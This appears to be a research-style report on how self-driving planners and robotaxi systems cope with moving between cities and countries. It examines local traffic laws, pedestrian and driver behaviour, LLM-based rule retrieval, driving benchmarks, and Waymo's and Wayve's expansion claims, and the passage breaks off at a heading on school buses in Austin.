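All 50 US states allow right turns on red unless a sign forbids them, but some cities restrict them, according to SlashGear's *Turning Right On Red Can Get You A Ticket*. The rule is so widespread partly because of energy policy. Under federal law, a state's energy-saving plan qualifies for federal aid only if the state permits the turn as far as safety allows (GovInfo, *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*).

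Section 1111 of New York State's traffic law, published by the New York State Senate as *Traffic-control signal indications*, excludes cities of a million or more people from the general permission to turn on red. New York City is the only city that large in the state. The correct decision can also depend on the vehicle, because the same section bars school buses carrying pupils from turning on red anywhere in the state.

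Many other rules differ in similar ways:

| Situation | One place | Another place |
|---|---|---|
| Junction with no signs or signals | Germany: the vehicle from the right goes first (section 8 of the road traffic regulations) | Britain: nobody has priority (Highway Code) |
| Right turn across oncoming traffic | Melbourne, where signed: a "hook turn" from the left side of the road (rule 34 of Victoria's road rules) | Sydney: from the right-hand lane |
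| School bus stopped with red lights flashing, across a divided road | New York: stop (section 1174 of the traffic law) | Massachusetts: may pass (state driver's manual) |
| Overtaking a cyclist | Germany: leave 1.5 m in towns, 2 m elsewhere (section 5) | California: leave 3 ft, or 0.9 m (section 21760 of the Vehicle Code) |
| Pedestrian waiting at a zebra crossing | Germany: let them cross (section 26) | Britain: a legal duty only once they step onto the crossing (Highway Code, rule 195) |
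| Bus lane during its posted hours | London: cars keep out (Highway Code, rule 141) | New York City: cars may enter to make the next right turn (section 4-12 of the city's traffic rules) |

Changing a single number in a traffic rule, such as the minimum gap for passing a cyclist, can require a different manoeuvre. If a cyclist takes up the first metre of a 3.8 m lane, a car 1.9 m wide can pass with a 0.9 m gap and stay in its lane. If the rule requires a 1.5 m gap, the car has to cross the centre line by 0.6 m, so it may need to wait for oncoming traffic.

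A planner trained only in Sydney would have no examples of a hook turn. To make one, the driver enters the junction on the left, stops near the far side, waits for the cross street's lights to turn green and then turns right. The Sydney planner would instead wait in the middle of the junction, probably on the tram tracks that the hook turn is meant to keep clear.

### Two wrong decisions, step by step

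A planner trained in Boston can make an illegal right turn in Manhattan even if it detects everything correctly and drives smoothly. It stops at a red light and finds no sign forbidding a turn on red. The turn would be legal in Boston, so the planner waits for the crossing to clear, finds a gap in the traffic and turns.

The same behaviour would be legal on the more than 300 New York streets where signs allow the turn (Bay News 9, *More than 300 New York City streets allow right on red*, 2019). The planner would act correctly there without understanding the signs. A planner moved from New York to Boston would make a milder mistake by waiting for green, which is legal but holds up the drivers behind.

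Priority to the right can cause a more dangerous error. The Boston planner is now driving at 30 km/h on a residential street in Berlin, and another car is approaching at the same speed from a side street on the right. Neither street has a sign, so the planner must give way. Massachusetts has a similar rule for cars that reach a junction together, but if most side streets in the training data had stop signs, the planner will have learned that cars coming out of them stop.

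Both cars are 25 m from the point where their paths cross and will reach it in three seconds. The planner predicts that the other car will stop, so it keeps its speed. The German driver in the other car expects the planner to give way and also keeps going. To stop before that point, the planner needs to brake at a gentle 1.4 m/s² if it starts at once. If it waits two seconds, it has 8.3 m left and must brake three times as hard.

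### Law, signs and practice

Rules posted on signs are the easiest for a model to follow, because the sign appears in the image. Cambridge, next to Boston, allows right turns on red except where a sign forbids them, and City of Cambridge (2014) lists those junctions. A model that can read the sign doesn't need its location to follow the rule. New York City forbids right turns on red except where a sign allows them, which FindLaw lists among the city's distinctive rules. At a junction there without such a sign, a model needs both its location and the law.

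Other rules have little effect on how people drive. Japanese law requires drivers to stop for pedestrians waiting at a crossing without signals, but for years most drivers didn't. Drivers can also be more cautious than the law requires. Bay News 9 found a New York driver who always waited at a red light because he didn't know that a sign there allowed turning on red.

Imitation learning copies the practice. It trains a planner to give a high probability to whatever human drivers did, so the best possible copy takes each action as often as they did:

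π(a|x) = P(a human driver does a in situation x)

The law doesn't appear in this formula. If 70% of drivers pass a waiting pedestrian, a model that copies them perfectly will do so 70% of the time, and a planner that always picks the most likely action will do so every time. A model trained on recordings from the new city therefore learns local habits, including illegal ones. The usual scoring also favors these habits, because a planner that stops for the pedestrian gets a high L2 error if the recorded driver didn't stop.

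One remedy is to train the driving model on encoded traffic rules as well as on human driving, as *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) does.

A planner trained in a simulator doesn't learn traffic law either, unless the reward includes it. Wang and colleagues' reward had no penalty for breaking traffic law, and they used Singapore's speed limits only to set up the scenarios. The planner's success rate of about 90% in Singapore is therefore not evidence that it drove legally.

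### Giving a planner the local handbook

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLaDA, a system that supplies the missing rules as text and needs no further training. LLaDA receives a plan such as "turn right", a description of the scene, anything unexpected (such as another driver honking) and the local driver's handbook. The language model GPT-4 picks one or two keywords, LLaDA finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them, and GPT-4 revises the plan to fit the rules.

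The LLaDA paper tests the method on GPT-Driver, a planner that is itself built on a language model. GPT-Driver was trained on the Singapore scenes in nuScenes and tested on Boston scenes, first alone and then with guidelines from LLaDA.

| | L2 error at 1, 2 and 3 s | Average L2 error | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Driver | 0.27, 0.59 and 1.04 m | 0.63 m | 0.58% |
| GPT-Driver with LLaDA | 0.27, 0.58 and 1.02 m | 0.62 m | 0.56% |

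An improvement of 1 cm is too small to show that the local rules helped. GPT-Driver also planned each path a second time after receiving the guidelines, and the test had no control with guidelines from the wrong handbook, so the second attempt alone could explain the gain. The test also didn't include a version of GPT-Driver trained in Boston, so the total loss from the move is unknown. The side of the road changed along with the rules. L2 error also has the same bias towards whatever the human drivers did.

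Li and colleagues also showed eight examples of LLaDA's advice to 24 people, three quarters of them from the United States. In about 70% of the responses, people rated the advice as strictly following the local law, and in 83% they rated it very or extremely helpful. Some people apparently found advice helpful without being sure it was legal.

When traffic on a German motorway is slow or stationary, cars in the leftmost lane must move left and the rest must move right, which opens a corridor for emergency vehicles. In one published example, LLaDA advises a Californian on a German highway to move right when an emergency vehicle is behind. That advice would be wrong for a driver in the leftmost lane of slow or stationary traffic, and it is what a Californian would do anyway.

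Li and colleagues acknowledge that LLaDA is too slow to run inside a car's control loop and depends on accurate descriptions of the scene. Wang and colleagues add that a traffic code doesn't cover how to drive smoothly through a particular road layout.

*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system that uses more kinds of documents: state law, city regulations, the driver's manual, court cases and a list of driving norms. The system sorts what it finds into mandatory rules and safety guidelines, then checks whether each possible action is legal and whether it is safe. On 30 written scenarios for Boston, GPT-4o chose correctly 76% of the time without the documents and 100% with them. Without them, it wrongly ruled out passing a school bus on a divided road and turning left on red from a one-way street onto another.

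The system would probably do worse in real driving than its perfect score suggests, because the researchers chose the scenarios by reading Boston's regulations and driver's manual. On real camera images from nuScenes, it was right in 32 of 35 samples chosen for their relevance to traffic rules.

With Singapore's documents in place of Boston's, the system also correctly rejected a right turn on red in Singapore. This is weak evidence that it can adapt to a new country, because right turns there cross oncoming traffic. The fair comparison with a right turn in Boston is a left turn in Singapore.

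### Testing models on several countries' rules

More recent work tests whether models know the rules of several countries, usually with multiple-choice questions. For *DriveCombo*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions from the traffic codes of five countries and illustrated them with simulated scenes. Each question names the country. The table gives the average scores of six commercial models from 2025, including GPT-5 pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

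| Country | Questions on one rule | Questions where rules conflict |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 86% | 43% |
| China | 86% | 42% |
| United Kingdom | 84% | 41% |
| Australia | 79% | 38% |
| Japan | 74% | 37% |

People scored above 98% on a sample of the questions. The models' scores differ by up to 12 points between countries, but they fall by about 40 points when rules conflict, such as when a police officer waves a car through a red light. Ma and colleagues decide which rule to follow using an order of priority that cites two Chinese laws. If they applied it to all five countries, some answers marked wrong could be right under local law.

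Letting five smaller models search the original rule books raised their average scores by only 3 to 5 points, while training on the benchmark's own questions added another 18 to 24. Much of the difficulty seems to be finding the relevant rule. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* that language models often retrieve irrelevant provisions or miss ones that apply. Organising the search around a structured list of traffic scenarios improved the matching of Chinese laws to scenarios by 29%.

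*GeoDrive-Bench* doesn't name the country, so a model has to infer it from clues such as number plates. When seven models also received the relevant rule, their scores rose by 12 to 19 points. InternVL3-8B, for example, went from 61% to 77%. But with the image removed, the rule raised its score by just as much, from 49% to 65%, so the gain doesn't show that the model can recognise when a rule applies on the road. The models did noticeably worse with a rule that didn't match the scene than with the correct one, so a car that retrieved the wrong country's rule could drive worse.

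*Can LVLMs Obtain a Driver's License?*, a 2024 benchmark, used driving-test questions from 14 countries. Some models scored zero on the questions from Japan, Korea and Spain. Random guessing should produce some correct answers on multiple-choice questions, so the zeros probably came from a problem with the language or answer format rather than ignorance of the rules.

### How much of a loss comes from rules?

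Nobody seems to have measured how much of a model's performance loss between cities comes from traffic rules alone. The closest figures come from *GeoDrive-Bench*, which sorted a sample of InternVL3-8B's wrong answers by cause. It attributed 84% of the sampled errors in Japan and 77% of those in India to the model lacking knowledge of the local rule or not applying it.

Those percentages can't be applied to driving. The researchers deliberately kept questions whose answers depend on the country, so rules were bound to cause many of the errors. They also count some failures to understand Japan's triangular stop sign as gaps in knowledge of the rules, though the model could equally have failed to recognise the sign.

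Differences in local traffic rules would probably worsen standard planning scores only slightly, because most driving doesn't depend on a local rule. If the correct action differs in 2% of scenes and the planner's error in those scenes rises by 2 m, the average L2 error rises by only 4 cm. Yet those scenes could include every illegal turn and every failure to give way. A useful test would score them separately and check the planner's actions against the law as well as against what the human driver did.

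A change in the law would be an even cleaner test. New York State lets New York City permit right turns on red by local law. If the city did so, the correct decision at thousands of junctions would change while the streets and vehicles stayed the same. Researchers could then test a planner trained on older recordings under the new rule, although local drivers might take a while to adjust.

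## Do local drivers, cyclists and pedestrians behave differently enough to matter?

People can drive, cycle and walk differently in two cities with the same traffic law and similar streets. For example, a driver in one city may leave room for a merging car where a driver in the other would close the gap. A planner has to predict what people will do next, and it learned to do so from people in its training city. The car may hit someone who steps out if the planner overestimates how cautious local people are, and it will brake unnecessarily if the planner underestimates their caution.

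### Crossing on red in Strasbourg and Nagoya

Some of the largest measured differences are between pedestrians. For *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* (2017), Pelé, Bellut and colleagues filmed people at three crossings in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya and noted the colour of the light for 5,445 of them. In Strasbourg 41.9% crossed on red, compared with 2.1% in Nagoya. Those percentages include many people who arrived on green. Among people who arrived on red, the figures were 76.3% and 5.7%.

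A prediction model trained in Nagoya would learn that people who reach a red light nearly always wait. In Strasbourg, that prediction would be wrong for three people in four. The model might also fail to predict that others will follow someone who crosses on red, because pedestrians in Strasbourg were twice as likely to do this as those in Nagoya.

Road design explains little of this difference. The speed limit was 50 km/h at every site. Pedestrians crossed on red less often on roads with more lanes. One Nagoya site had six lanes, but the other three had only one or two.

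Traffic and enforcement are harder to rule out. The red-light counts don't include how many cars were approaching, and people at a busy crossing get fewer chances to cross. The study didn't measure policing or fines. Pelé and colleagues think culture is the probable cause, and suggest that people in Japan fear criticism more than a fine. They recommend repeating the counts elsewhere in both countries, since one city may not be typical of its country.

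### The same street in two countries

*Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo who walked across the same two-lane road, with the same traffic, in virtual reality. Cars approached from both directions at 30 km/h, with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds between them. The participants in Japan waited for larger gaps.

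This is better evidence of a difference between people, though the direction of traffic could have exaggerated that difference. In the paper's example, cars in the near lane come from the left, as they do in Germany. If the Tokyo participants saw the same traffic, the cars weren't coming from the side they were used to, which could make anyone more careful.

A planner also can't directly use gaps measured in virtual reality. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a study in Virginia that compared a real crosswalk with a virtual one. The critical gap, roughly the shortest that a typical pedestrian accepts, was 5.12 seconds on the street and 7 seconds in the headset. With cars at 30 km/h, the next car would be about 43 m away for the street gap and 58 m away for the headset gap.

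*Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024) describes another virtual test, in which Spanish participants took more risks than Australian ones. The surrounding group influenced them even when the automated car did not yield. The scene was very simple, with a single approaching vehicle.

The same pedestrians could seem bolder in a city with faster roads, which can look like a difference in culture. According to *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), some studies found that people accept a given time gap more often when the car is faster. The likely reason is that the faster car is farther away. A car that will arrive in four seconds is 33 m away at 30 km/h and 56 m away at 50 km/h.

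### What drivers report about themselves

Drivers' answers to a questionnaire may not mean the same thing in each country. *Investigating Driving Styles* (2021) gave 215 Chinese and 240 British drivers a standard questionnaire with 44 items. The British answers grouped into six styles much like those in earlier research, including "patient", "careful" and "anxious". The Chinese answers also grouped into six styles, but these used only 40 of the items and included a new "inattentive" style. If the items group differently, a Chinese and a British driver with the same score for patience may not be equally patient.

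In a smaller survey, *Analysis of Cross-Cultural Trust and Vehicle Operation Metrics for Self-Driving Cars*, Tolbert and Nojoumian asked 50 people in the United States, 66 in Germany and 41 in Panama what they expected from autonomous vehicles. Answers like these can help a company decide how its car should feel to passengers, but a planner can't use them to estimate how many seconds a local driver leaves before pulling out.

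### What drivers do on the road

Recordings avoid the problems of self-report, but those from different places usually show different roads as well as different drivers. The *INTERACTION Dataset* (2019) comes closer than most to a fair comparison, with drone recordings of roundabouts in the United States, Germany and China, where traffic drives on the right and entering vehicles must yield.

*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) used an algorithm to infer how drivers were behaving as they entered the American and German roundabouts. The American drivers were split fairly evenly between selfish (31%), courteous (31%) and confident driving (38%). In Germany, 51% of the driving was confident and only 14% was courteous. But courteous driving was much more common at a second American roundabout, which had different signs. Because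 the German data came from only one roundabout, its signs or shape could explain the difference between the countries as much as its drivers could.

Highway data has the same weakness. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared one dataset each from Germany, China and the United States. Most German speeds were between 54 and 162 km/h, while the Chinese and American ones were between 0 and 90 km/h. The paper presents this as a difference in driving culture, but congestion could also explain the lower speeds.

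*Cross-Cultural Analysis of Car-Following Dynamics* (Taourarti, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) compared ten datasets and found that the ranges of ordinary driving overlapped substantially. Chinese drivers kept the shortest distances, yet their time to collision, which is how long two cars would take to collide if neither changed speed, was high at around 16 seconds. Following closely doesn't necessarily mean approaching quickly, since a driver 10 m behind another car has a time to collision of 16 seconds when closing at about 0.6 m/s.

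The traffic around a driver also changes how that person drives. *Consistency Analysis of Drivers’ Car-Following Behaviors* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that estimates of the same driver's car-following behavior varied greatly between slow, medium and fast traffic. *Analyses on the heterogeneity of carfollowing behaviour* studied 20 Chinese and 21 German drivers in a simulator and found that four of the five measures of driving depended on the scenario.

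*StylePredict* (2020) also links differences between countries to traffic. Drivers in India and China changed lanes and weaved more than those in the United States and Singapore, which the paper connects to denser traffic with a wider mix of vehicles. This suggests that the weaving is an effect of traffic rather than culture, and a driver from Boston might well start weaving in Delhi. A planner has to account for the weaving whatever its cause.

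### Describing a driver with five numbers

Simulators often move traffic with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead. In its usual form, the acceleration is

a = A × [1 − (v / v0)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

where v is the driver's speed, s is the actual gap to the car ahead and s* is the gap the driver wants:

s* = s0 + vT + v × Δv / (2√(AB))

Here Δv is how fast the driver is closing on the car ahead. The five parameters are the target speed v0, the minimum gap s0, the headway time T, the maximum acceleration A and the deceleration B. On an empty road, the car speeds up to v0. If the gap becomes much shorter than s*, the last term in the first formula outweighs the rest and the car brakes.

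Vasudevan and colleagues fitted these parameters to each city in nuPlan. They simulated the traffic with many combinations of values and kept the one that put vehicles closest to their recorded positions. The fitted target speed was 10 m/s in every city. The last two columns give the formula's results for a driver travelling at 8 m/s (29 km/h).

| City | Minimum gap | Headway time | Maximum acceleration | Maximum deceleration | Gap wanted behind a car at the same speed | Gap wanted behind a stopped car |
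|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1.0 m | 1.5 s | 2.0 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | 13.0 m | 25 m |
| Pittsburgh | 2.0 m | 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | 6.0 m | 21 m |
| Singapore | 2.5 m | 1.5 s | 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 14.5 m | 37 m |
| Las Vegas | 1.0 m | 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 5.0 m | 42 m |

Vasudevan and colleagues describe Boston drivers as more aggressive than Pittsburgh drivers, partly because their minimum gap is smaller. But in steady traffic, the desired gap fitted to Boston drivers is shorter than Pittsburgh's only below 1 m/s, which is slower than walking pace. At 8 m/s, it is more than twice as long. Las Vegas drivers are the least aggressive in acceleration and deceleration but follow the car ahead most closely.

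The individual values may not mean much, because the fit only compares positions, and a short minimum gap with a long headway time can give the same spacing as a long minimum gap with a short headway time. Vasudevan and colleagues also measured gaps directly and found shorter ones in Boston than in Pittsburgh. But these gaps were between the recording car and the vehicle ahead, so they show how the people hired to collect the data drove.

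### Four cities or sixteen kinds of driving

Vasudevan and colleagues' planner, AdaptiveDriver, uses the fitted parameters to predict how traffic will respond to each possible path. One version uses the four sets of city parameters. Another uses 16 clusters, made by fitting the parameters to each recording separately and grouping similar results. A neural network picks the cluster based on the map and the last two seconds of traffic. The table compares both versions with PDM-C, an earlier planner that predicts that other vehicles will keep a constant speed. Scores are out of 100 and cover progress, safety, comfort and some traffic rules.

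| Planner | Standard test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-C | 91.8 | 75.2 |
| AdaptiveDriver, four city models | 93.3 | 78.0 |
| AdaptiveDriver, 16 clusters | 93.5 | 78.9 |

Sixteen clusters worked better than four city models, which suggests that driving varies within a city as well as between cities. Boston drivers might, for example, tailgate in town and drive more carefully on highways. Pedestrian behavior may vary in the same way, since Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues also improved their predictions by clustering the data from Germany and Japan.

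The clusters' advantage is small, at 0.2 to 0.9 points. The gain from PDM-C to the city models is larger, but the city models both make the predicted traffic react to the planner and vary those reactions by city. No planner in the comparison uses a single reactive model for all four cities, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from modeling local habits.

Scores differed between cities by more than any of these gains on the standard test. On a smaller test with equal numbers of 14 scenario types from each city, the cluster version scored 97.3 in Las Vegas and 92.4 in Pittsburgh. PDM-C, which uses no information about local drivers, had almost the same gap (95.2 and 90.6), so Pittsburgh was probably just harder. Las Vegas was the hardest city in *TerraZero*, so which city is hardest depends on the planner and the test.

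Vasudevan and colleagues then removed one city at a time from the training data for the network that picks the cluster. The table shows how many points the score fell in the removed city, both when traffic reacts to the planner and when it repeats its recorded movements.

| City left out | Loss with reacting traffic | Loss with recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Singapore | 0.08 | 0.17 |
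| Boston | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Pittsburgh | 0.40 | 0.79 |

The paper concludes that clusters generalise to new cities better than city models do. That may be true, but the test included only clusters. In that test, never having seen a city's drivers lowered this planner's score by less than one point.

Even that result is weaker than it looks, because the reactive version of nuPlan moves the other vehicles with the same IDM settings in every city. A simulated driver in Boston responds just like one in Singapore, so a planner that understood Boston drivers perfectly would gain little from that knowledge. In the non-reactive version, the other vehicles replay recorded local driving, but they can't respond to anything the planner does.

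### Changing the behaviour and keeping the map

The two versions of the nuPlan test still give some idea of how much other drivers can matter, because the streets and starting positions are the same in both. Vasudevan and colleagues list a score of 94.0 for repeating the human driver's exact path among the recorded vehicles, and 75.9 among vehicles that follow the IDM. Part of this 18-point drop is artificial, since a replayed car can't adjust when the others depart from the recording. PDM-C can adjust, and switching from recorded to IDM vehicles lowered its score by less than a point on the standard test and raised it by 10 on the hard one.

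*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM vehicles with learned ones that yield, change lanes and cut in. With this change, the score of a simple planner that also uses the IDM dropped from 72.4 to 70.8 on one set of scenarios and from 62.3 to 57.5 on a harder one. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests its planner with recorded, IDM and learned traffic. Both papers compare cruder traffic with more realistic traffic, but no published test seems to replace one city's drivers with another's on the same map.

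The Singapore simulations described earlier don't fill this gap, because copies of the planner drove all the cars in the main test. A planner that had also learned from recordings of Singapore drivers did only modestly better than one that had practised on the map alone, but neither had to deal with local drivers in that test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that local driving culture is hard to capture from a map.

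A direct test could use Boston and Pittsburgh, where people drive on the same side of the road and traffic density is similar. Researchers would train one traffic model on each city's recordings, then run both on the Boston map with the same number of vehicles and starting positions. If a planner trained with Boston traffic did worse among the Pittsburgh drivers, testing a second planner trained with Pittsburgh traffic would show whether those drivers are harder to deal with in general. Vasudevan and colleagues have run identical opening scenes with different cities' parameters, but only to illustrate the predictions inside their planner.

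The traffic models would need to do more than the IDM, which keeps each car in its lane and reacts only to the vehicle ahead. It can't represent a driver who waves someone through or forces a merge. It also can't represent horn use or lane discipline, which *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (2024) says vary even within a country.

Simulated pedestrians and cyclists would have to react to the planner too. nuPlan only replays their recorded movements because, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains, their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. A planner tested in nuPlan would never encounter a pedestrian who crosses on red because they saw it slow down. There seems to be no test of how well a model trained in one country predicts cyclists' behaviour in another.

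A traffic model trained on Boston recordings would also learn how people drive on Boston's particular streets, so the comparison would still include some of the effect of road layout. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording drivers at closely matched junctions in both cities, as the drone teams tried to do with roundabouts.

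## What do robotaxi developers say changes in a new city?

Robotaxi companies regularly take a working system to another city and find out what goes wrong, a test that researchers can only approximate with public datasets. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was carrying passengers without a driver in 15 US cities by September 2026. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* describes its process for new cities as of November 2025, when its cars were about to go driverless in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. The company compares the car's driving in the new city with an established baseline, identifies local characteristics and, where needed, refines the AI to handle them. Waymo says each new city brings fewer of these local differences.

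That may be true, but the announcement doesn't include a list of the differences or a score from before the refinements. All five cities are also in Texas and Florida, so the number of surprises could fall either because the software has become more general or because cities such as Houston and Dallas are similar.

Launch times don't establish which changes between cities are hardest for the model. Judging by Waymo's posts, Houston and Dallas went from the first driverless tests to the first public riders in about three months at most, early in 2026. Denver, San Diego and Tampa took about two months that summer. A difference that small could come from the supply of cars or the time to set up depots.

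### What stays the same on the car

Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar everywhere, and presumably labels all its recordings under one set of rules. Sensors and labels therefore change much less between Phoenix and Miami than between KITTI and Waymo's public dataset. Lidar beams and box-drawing rules change little between one company's cities, so their absence from its list of local problems isn't evidence that changing them is harmless.

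The equipment does vary somewhat, though. Waymo runs two generations of its driving system on several vehicle models. When it added the Hyundai IONIQ 5, Waymo (2026) put a specialist back in the car to validate the system on the new vehicle, even though the same generation of software was about to go driverless in four more cities.

Wayve, a London company that develops driving software for carmakers, said in a March 2025 press release, *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US* (Automotive World), that its model's performance on a new vehicle platform improved eightfold after training on 100 hours of data from that vehicle. Before that training, the model must have performed at no more than an eighth of the level it reached, so changing the car greatly reduced its performance even though Wayve controlled its own data.

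### What the companies say they had to teach

Waymo and Wayve give more detail about moves abroad. Waymo's page on Munich lists what its system must learn there, and EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* does the same for Wayve's move from Britain to the United States. The table combines these lists with the companies' other statements.

| Factor | Waymo | Wayve |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the road | Left-hand traffic in Tokyo | Right-hand traffic in the US |
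| Traffic rules | German law, including right of way for pedestrians and cyclists | Four-way stops and right turns on red in the US |
| Signs | Vienna Convention signs in Munich | American signs |
| Road layout | Narrow streets in Tokyo, "unique road geography" in Munich | Short freeway on-ramps in the US |
| Behaviour | Dense crowds in Tokyo, lane discipline in Munich | American driving habits |
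| Weather | Snow and ice | Snow in Germany |

These lists show which differences the companies noticed, but not how many errors each one caused. Car size is missing from both lists, perhaps because a little local data can correct for it, as it largely did between KITTI and Waymo.

### Maps, taxi drivers and a simulated London

When Waymo enters a new city, people first drive its cars by hand to map the streets. The system then drives with a specialist behind the wheel, and later without one. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, Waymo (2026) describes its detailed maps as a kind of memory that helps in poor visibility and on complicated roads. Waymo also uses the maps to speed up validation before the first driverless trips.

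A self-driving car needs practice on unfamiliar roads as well as a map of them. In the Singapore simulations described earlier, the Boston planner had to practise on the new map before it could reliably stay on the road. Waymo took a similar step in London. By April 2026, people had driven its cars there for tens of thousands of miles, and the company had used that driving to train its system in a simulated version of the city (Waymo, 2026). Waymo began supervised autonomous driving in London that month and planned a public launch for later in the year.

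In Tokyo, the process has taken longer. The system had to learn to drive in left-hand traffic, among other things, according to The Robot Report. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxis Moving Forward in Japan with Partners* (2025) reports that drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu would record seven of the city's wards to build a simulation of local traffic and roads. The drivers have been driving the cars on main roads and narrow side streets since April 2025 (Waymo, 2026). The cars now drive themselves under supervision, and Waymo plans for about 100 of them to serve the public eventually, according to its *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*.

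That is at least 20 months from the first recordings to the first public riders. Munich should take about 16 months, from August 2026 to late 2027, and Waymo expects its first riders in Toronto in 2028. These times are a poor measure of how different the cities are, because they include waiting for permits. Permits are also weak evidence that software transfers easily. *Waymo brings fully autonomous driving to five more US cities* (Awan, 2025) mentions that the Chinese company WeRide had approval for driverless robotaxis in Switzerland, but that approval doesn't show how much WeRide had to retrain its system.

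### Snow and freeways

Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov has said snow and ice are among the toughest conditions for self-driving cars. Euronews (2026) reported in August that the company still kept safety drivers in its cars in US cities with harsh winters. Yet in answer to a question about winter on its Munich page, Waymo says it already operates in several US cities where it snows every year. The report and Waymo's answer can both be true if "operates" includes driving with a safety driver.

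By mid-September, Waymo was carrying public riders in Denver, where snow is common, so the winter of 2026–27 could provide much better evidence about driving in snow than anything the company has published. Comparing how often Waymo suspends service in Denver and in Dallas would be useful, since a company can avoid errors in snow by keeping its cars parked.

Freeways are a separate step even within one city. Dallas residents could ride in Waymo's cars on ordinary streets from February 2026, but in August the company was only about to begin driverless tests on the city's freeways. Waymo also chooses which districts to serve, so opening in a city doesn't mean that the car can handle all of it. Its service area in Las Vegas was 24 square miles in October.

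### How many hours of local driving did Wayve need?

Wayve's software doesn't use detailed maps, so it has to work out the road layout from its sensors. The company has published more than Waymo about how performance changes with local data:

| Move | Local data or time | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain to the US | 100 hours | Five times the initial performance |
| Britain to the US | 500 hours over eight weeks | A "40X" improvement, at or near the British level |
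| Britain and the US to Germany | None | Three times the initial performance in the US |
| To Japan | One month | Twice the initial performance |
| To a new vehicle | 100 hours | Eight times the initial performance |

Five hundred hours is little data for a company, but it is about 90 times the length of the whole nuScenes dataset. Waymo probably collected more in London, since even 20,000 miles at an average of 15 mph would take about 1,300 hours. But Waymo wants to remove the driver, while Wayve's cars had a supervisor.

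Neither the press release nor EV Magazine defines the measure of performance or specifies whether the 40-fold improvement includes the first fivefold one. If it does, and the final performance matched the British level, the model began in the United States at about a fortieth of that level. For example, if the measure was miles between interventions and the model averaged 200 in Britain, it would have averaged 5 at first in the United States, 25 after 100 hours of local data and 200 after 500 hours. If the 40-fold gain came on top of the fivefold one, it would have started at only 1 mile.

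This is a rough estimate of the loss before adaptation, a figure companies seldom publish. It suggests that the loss was very large and that a few weeks of local driving removed most of it. Some of the loss may have remained, since Automotive World describes the final result as "approaching" British performance, though the magazine calls it comparable.

The estimate can't be divided among the side of the road, signs, rules and road layout, because they all changed at once, as they do in academic tests between Boston and Singapore. Wayve's checks on individual skills, such as turning right on red and merging, could help separate their effects. EV Magazine reports that pass rates rose as the local data grew from 10 to 500 hours, but gives no pass rates for individual skills.

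Wayve attributes its better start in Germany to more varied training data. In the invented example, the model would drive 15 miles between interventions there, still far below the British level. A simpler explanation for the better start is that the model had already learned to drive on the right in the United States. Training one model on British and American data and another on British and Japanese data, then testing both in Germany, would help separate the two explanations. Britain and Japan both drive on the left, so only the first model would have learned to drive on the right.

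UKTN (2025) reports that the software completed its first drives in Japan on the first day and doubled its score on an internal measure within a month. EVMagz describes the local datasets as small and targeted. Completing a drive is a weak test if someone can take over, and without the starting score we can't tell whether the doubled score is mediocre or excellent.

### Five hundred cities

In 2025 Wayve also set out to drive one model through 500 cities without adjusting it for any of them. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) covers the first 90, in Europe, North America and Asia. About 62% of the 90 cities were new to the company's test fleet. Only 14%, or about 13 cities, had no earlier data at all, and another 47% had sparse data from carmakers or other fleets. Most of the new cities therefore did not strictly test zero-shot transfer.

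The cars drove for more than 10,000 hours, always under supervision, and half of that time was in dense urban areas. The model ran in a wide range of places, including Alpine hairpin bends and the backstreets of Yokohama. That should be plenty of driving to compare how often a person had to correct the model in cities with and without earlier data, but Wayve didn't publish intervention rates.

Wayve (2026) later announced that it had driven "zero-shot" in over 500 cities within a year. The claim appeared in a press release about a $1.2 billion investment round, where a company has a strong incentive to present its software as general. Wayve planned robotaxi trials for 2026 and supervised driving in consumer cars from 2027, so it had tested its software in the 500 cities but did not offer a driverless service there.

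### What a good crash record can show

Waymo publishes better evidence on safety. In September 2026, it compared 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco with human driving in the same areas, and reported 82% fewer injury-causing crashes. Comparing the car with local drivers corrects for some cities being harder to drive in, much as comparing a model with an in-target reference does.

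Atlanta is the most useful case because it was new to the analysis. Over 5.4 million miles there, Waymo found 86% fewer injury crashes than expected from human drivers, about as good as its overall result. It also had no serious-injury crashes, compared with about 1.2 expected from human drivers. The serious-injury result means little by itself, since a human-level driver would have about a 30% chance of having no such crashes over the same distance.

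These results show that the adapted system was safe in Atlanta, but not how much adapting it needed. All five areas also have little snow, and traffic drives on the right in each. Crash statistics leave out dangerous mistakes that happen not to hurt anyone, including several of the local incidents on record.

### School buses in Austin

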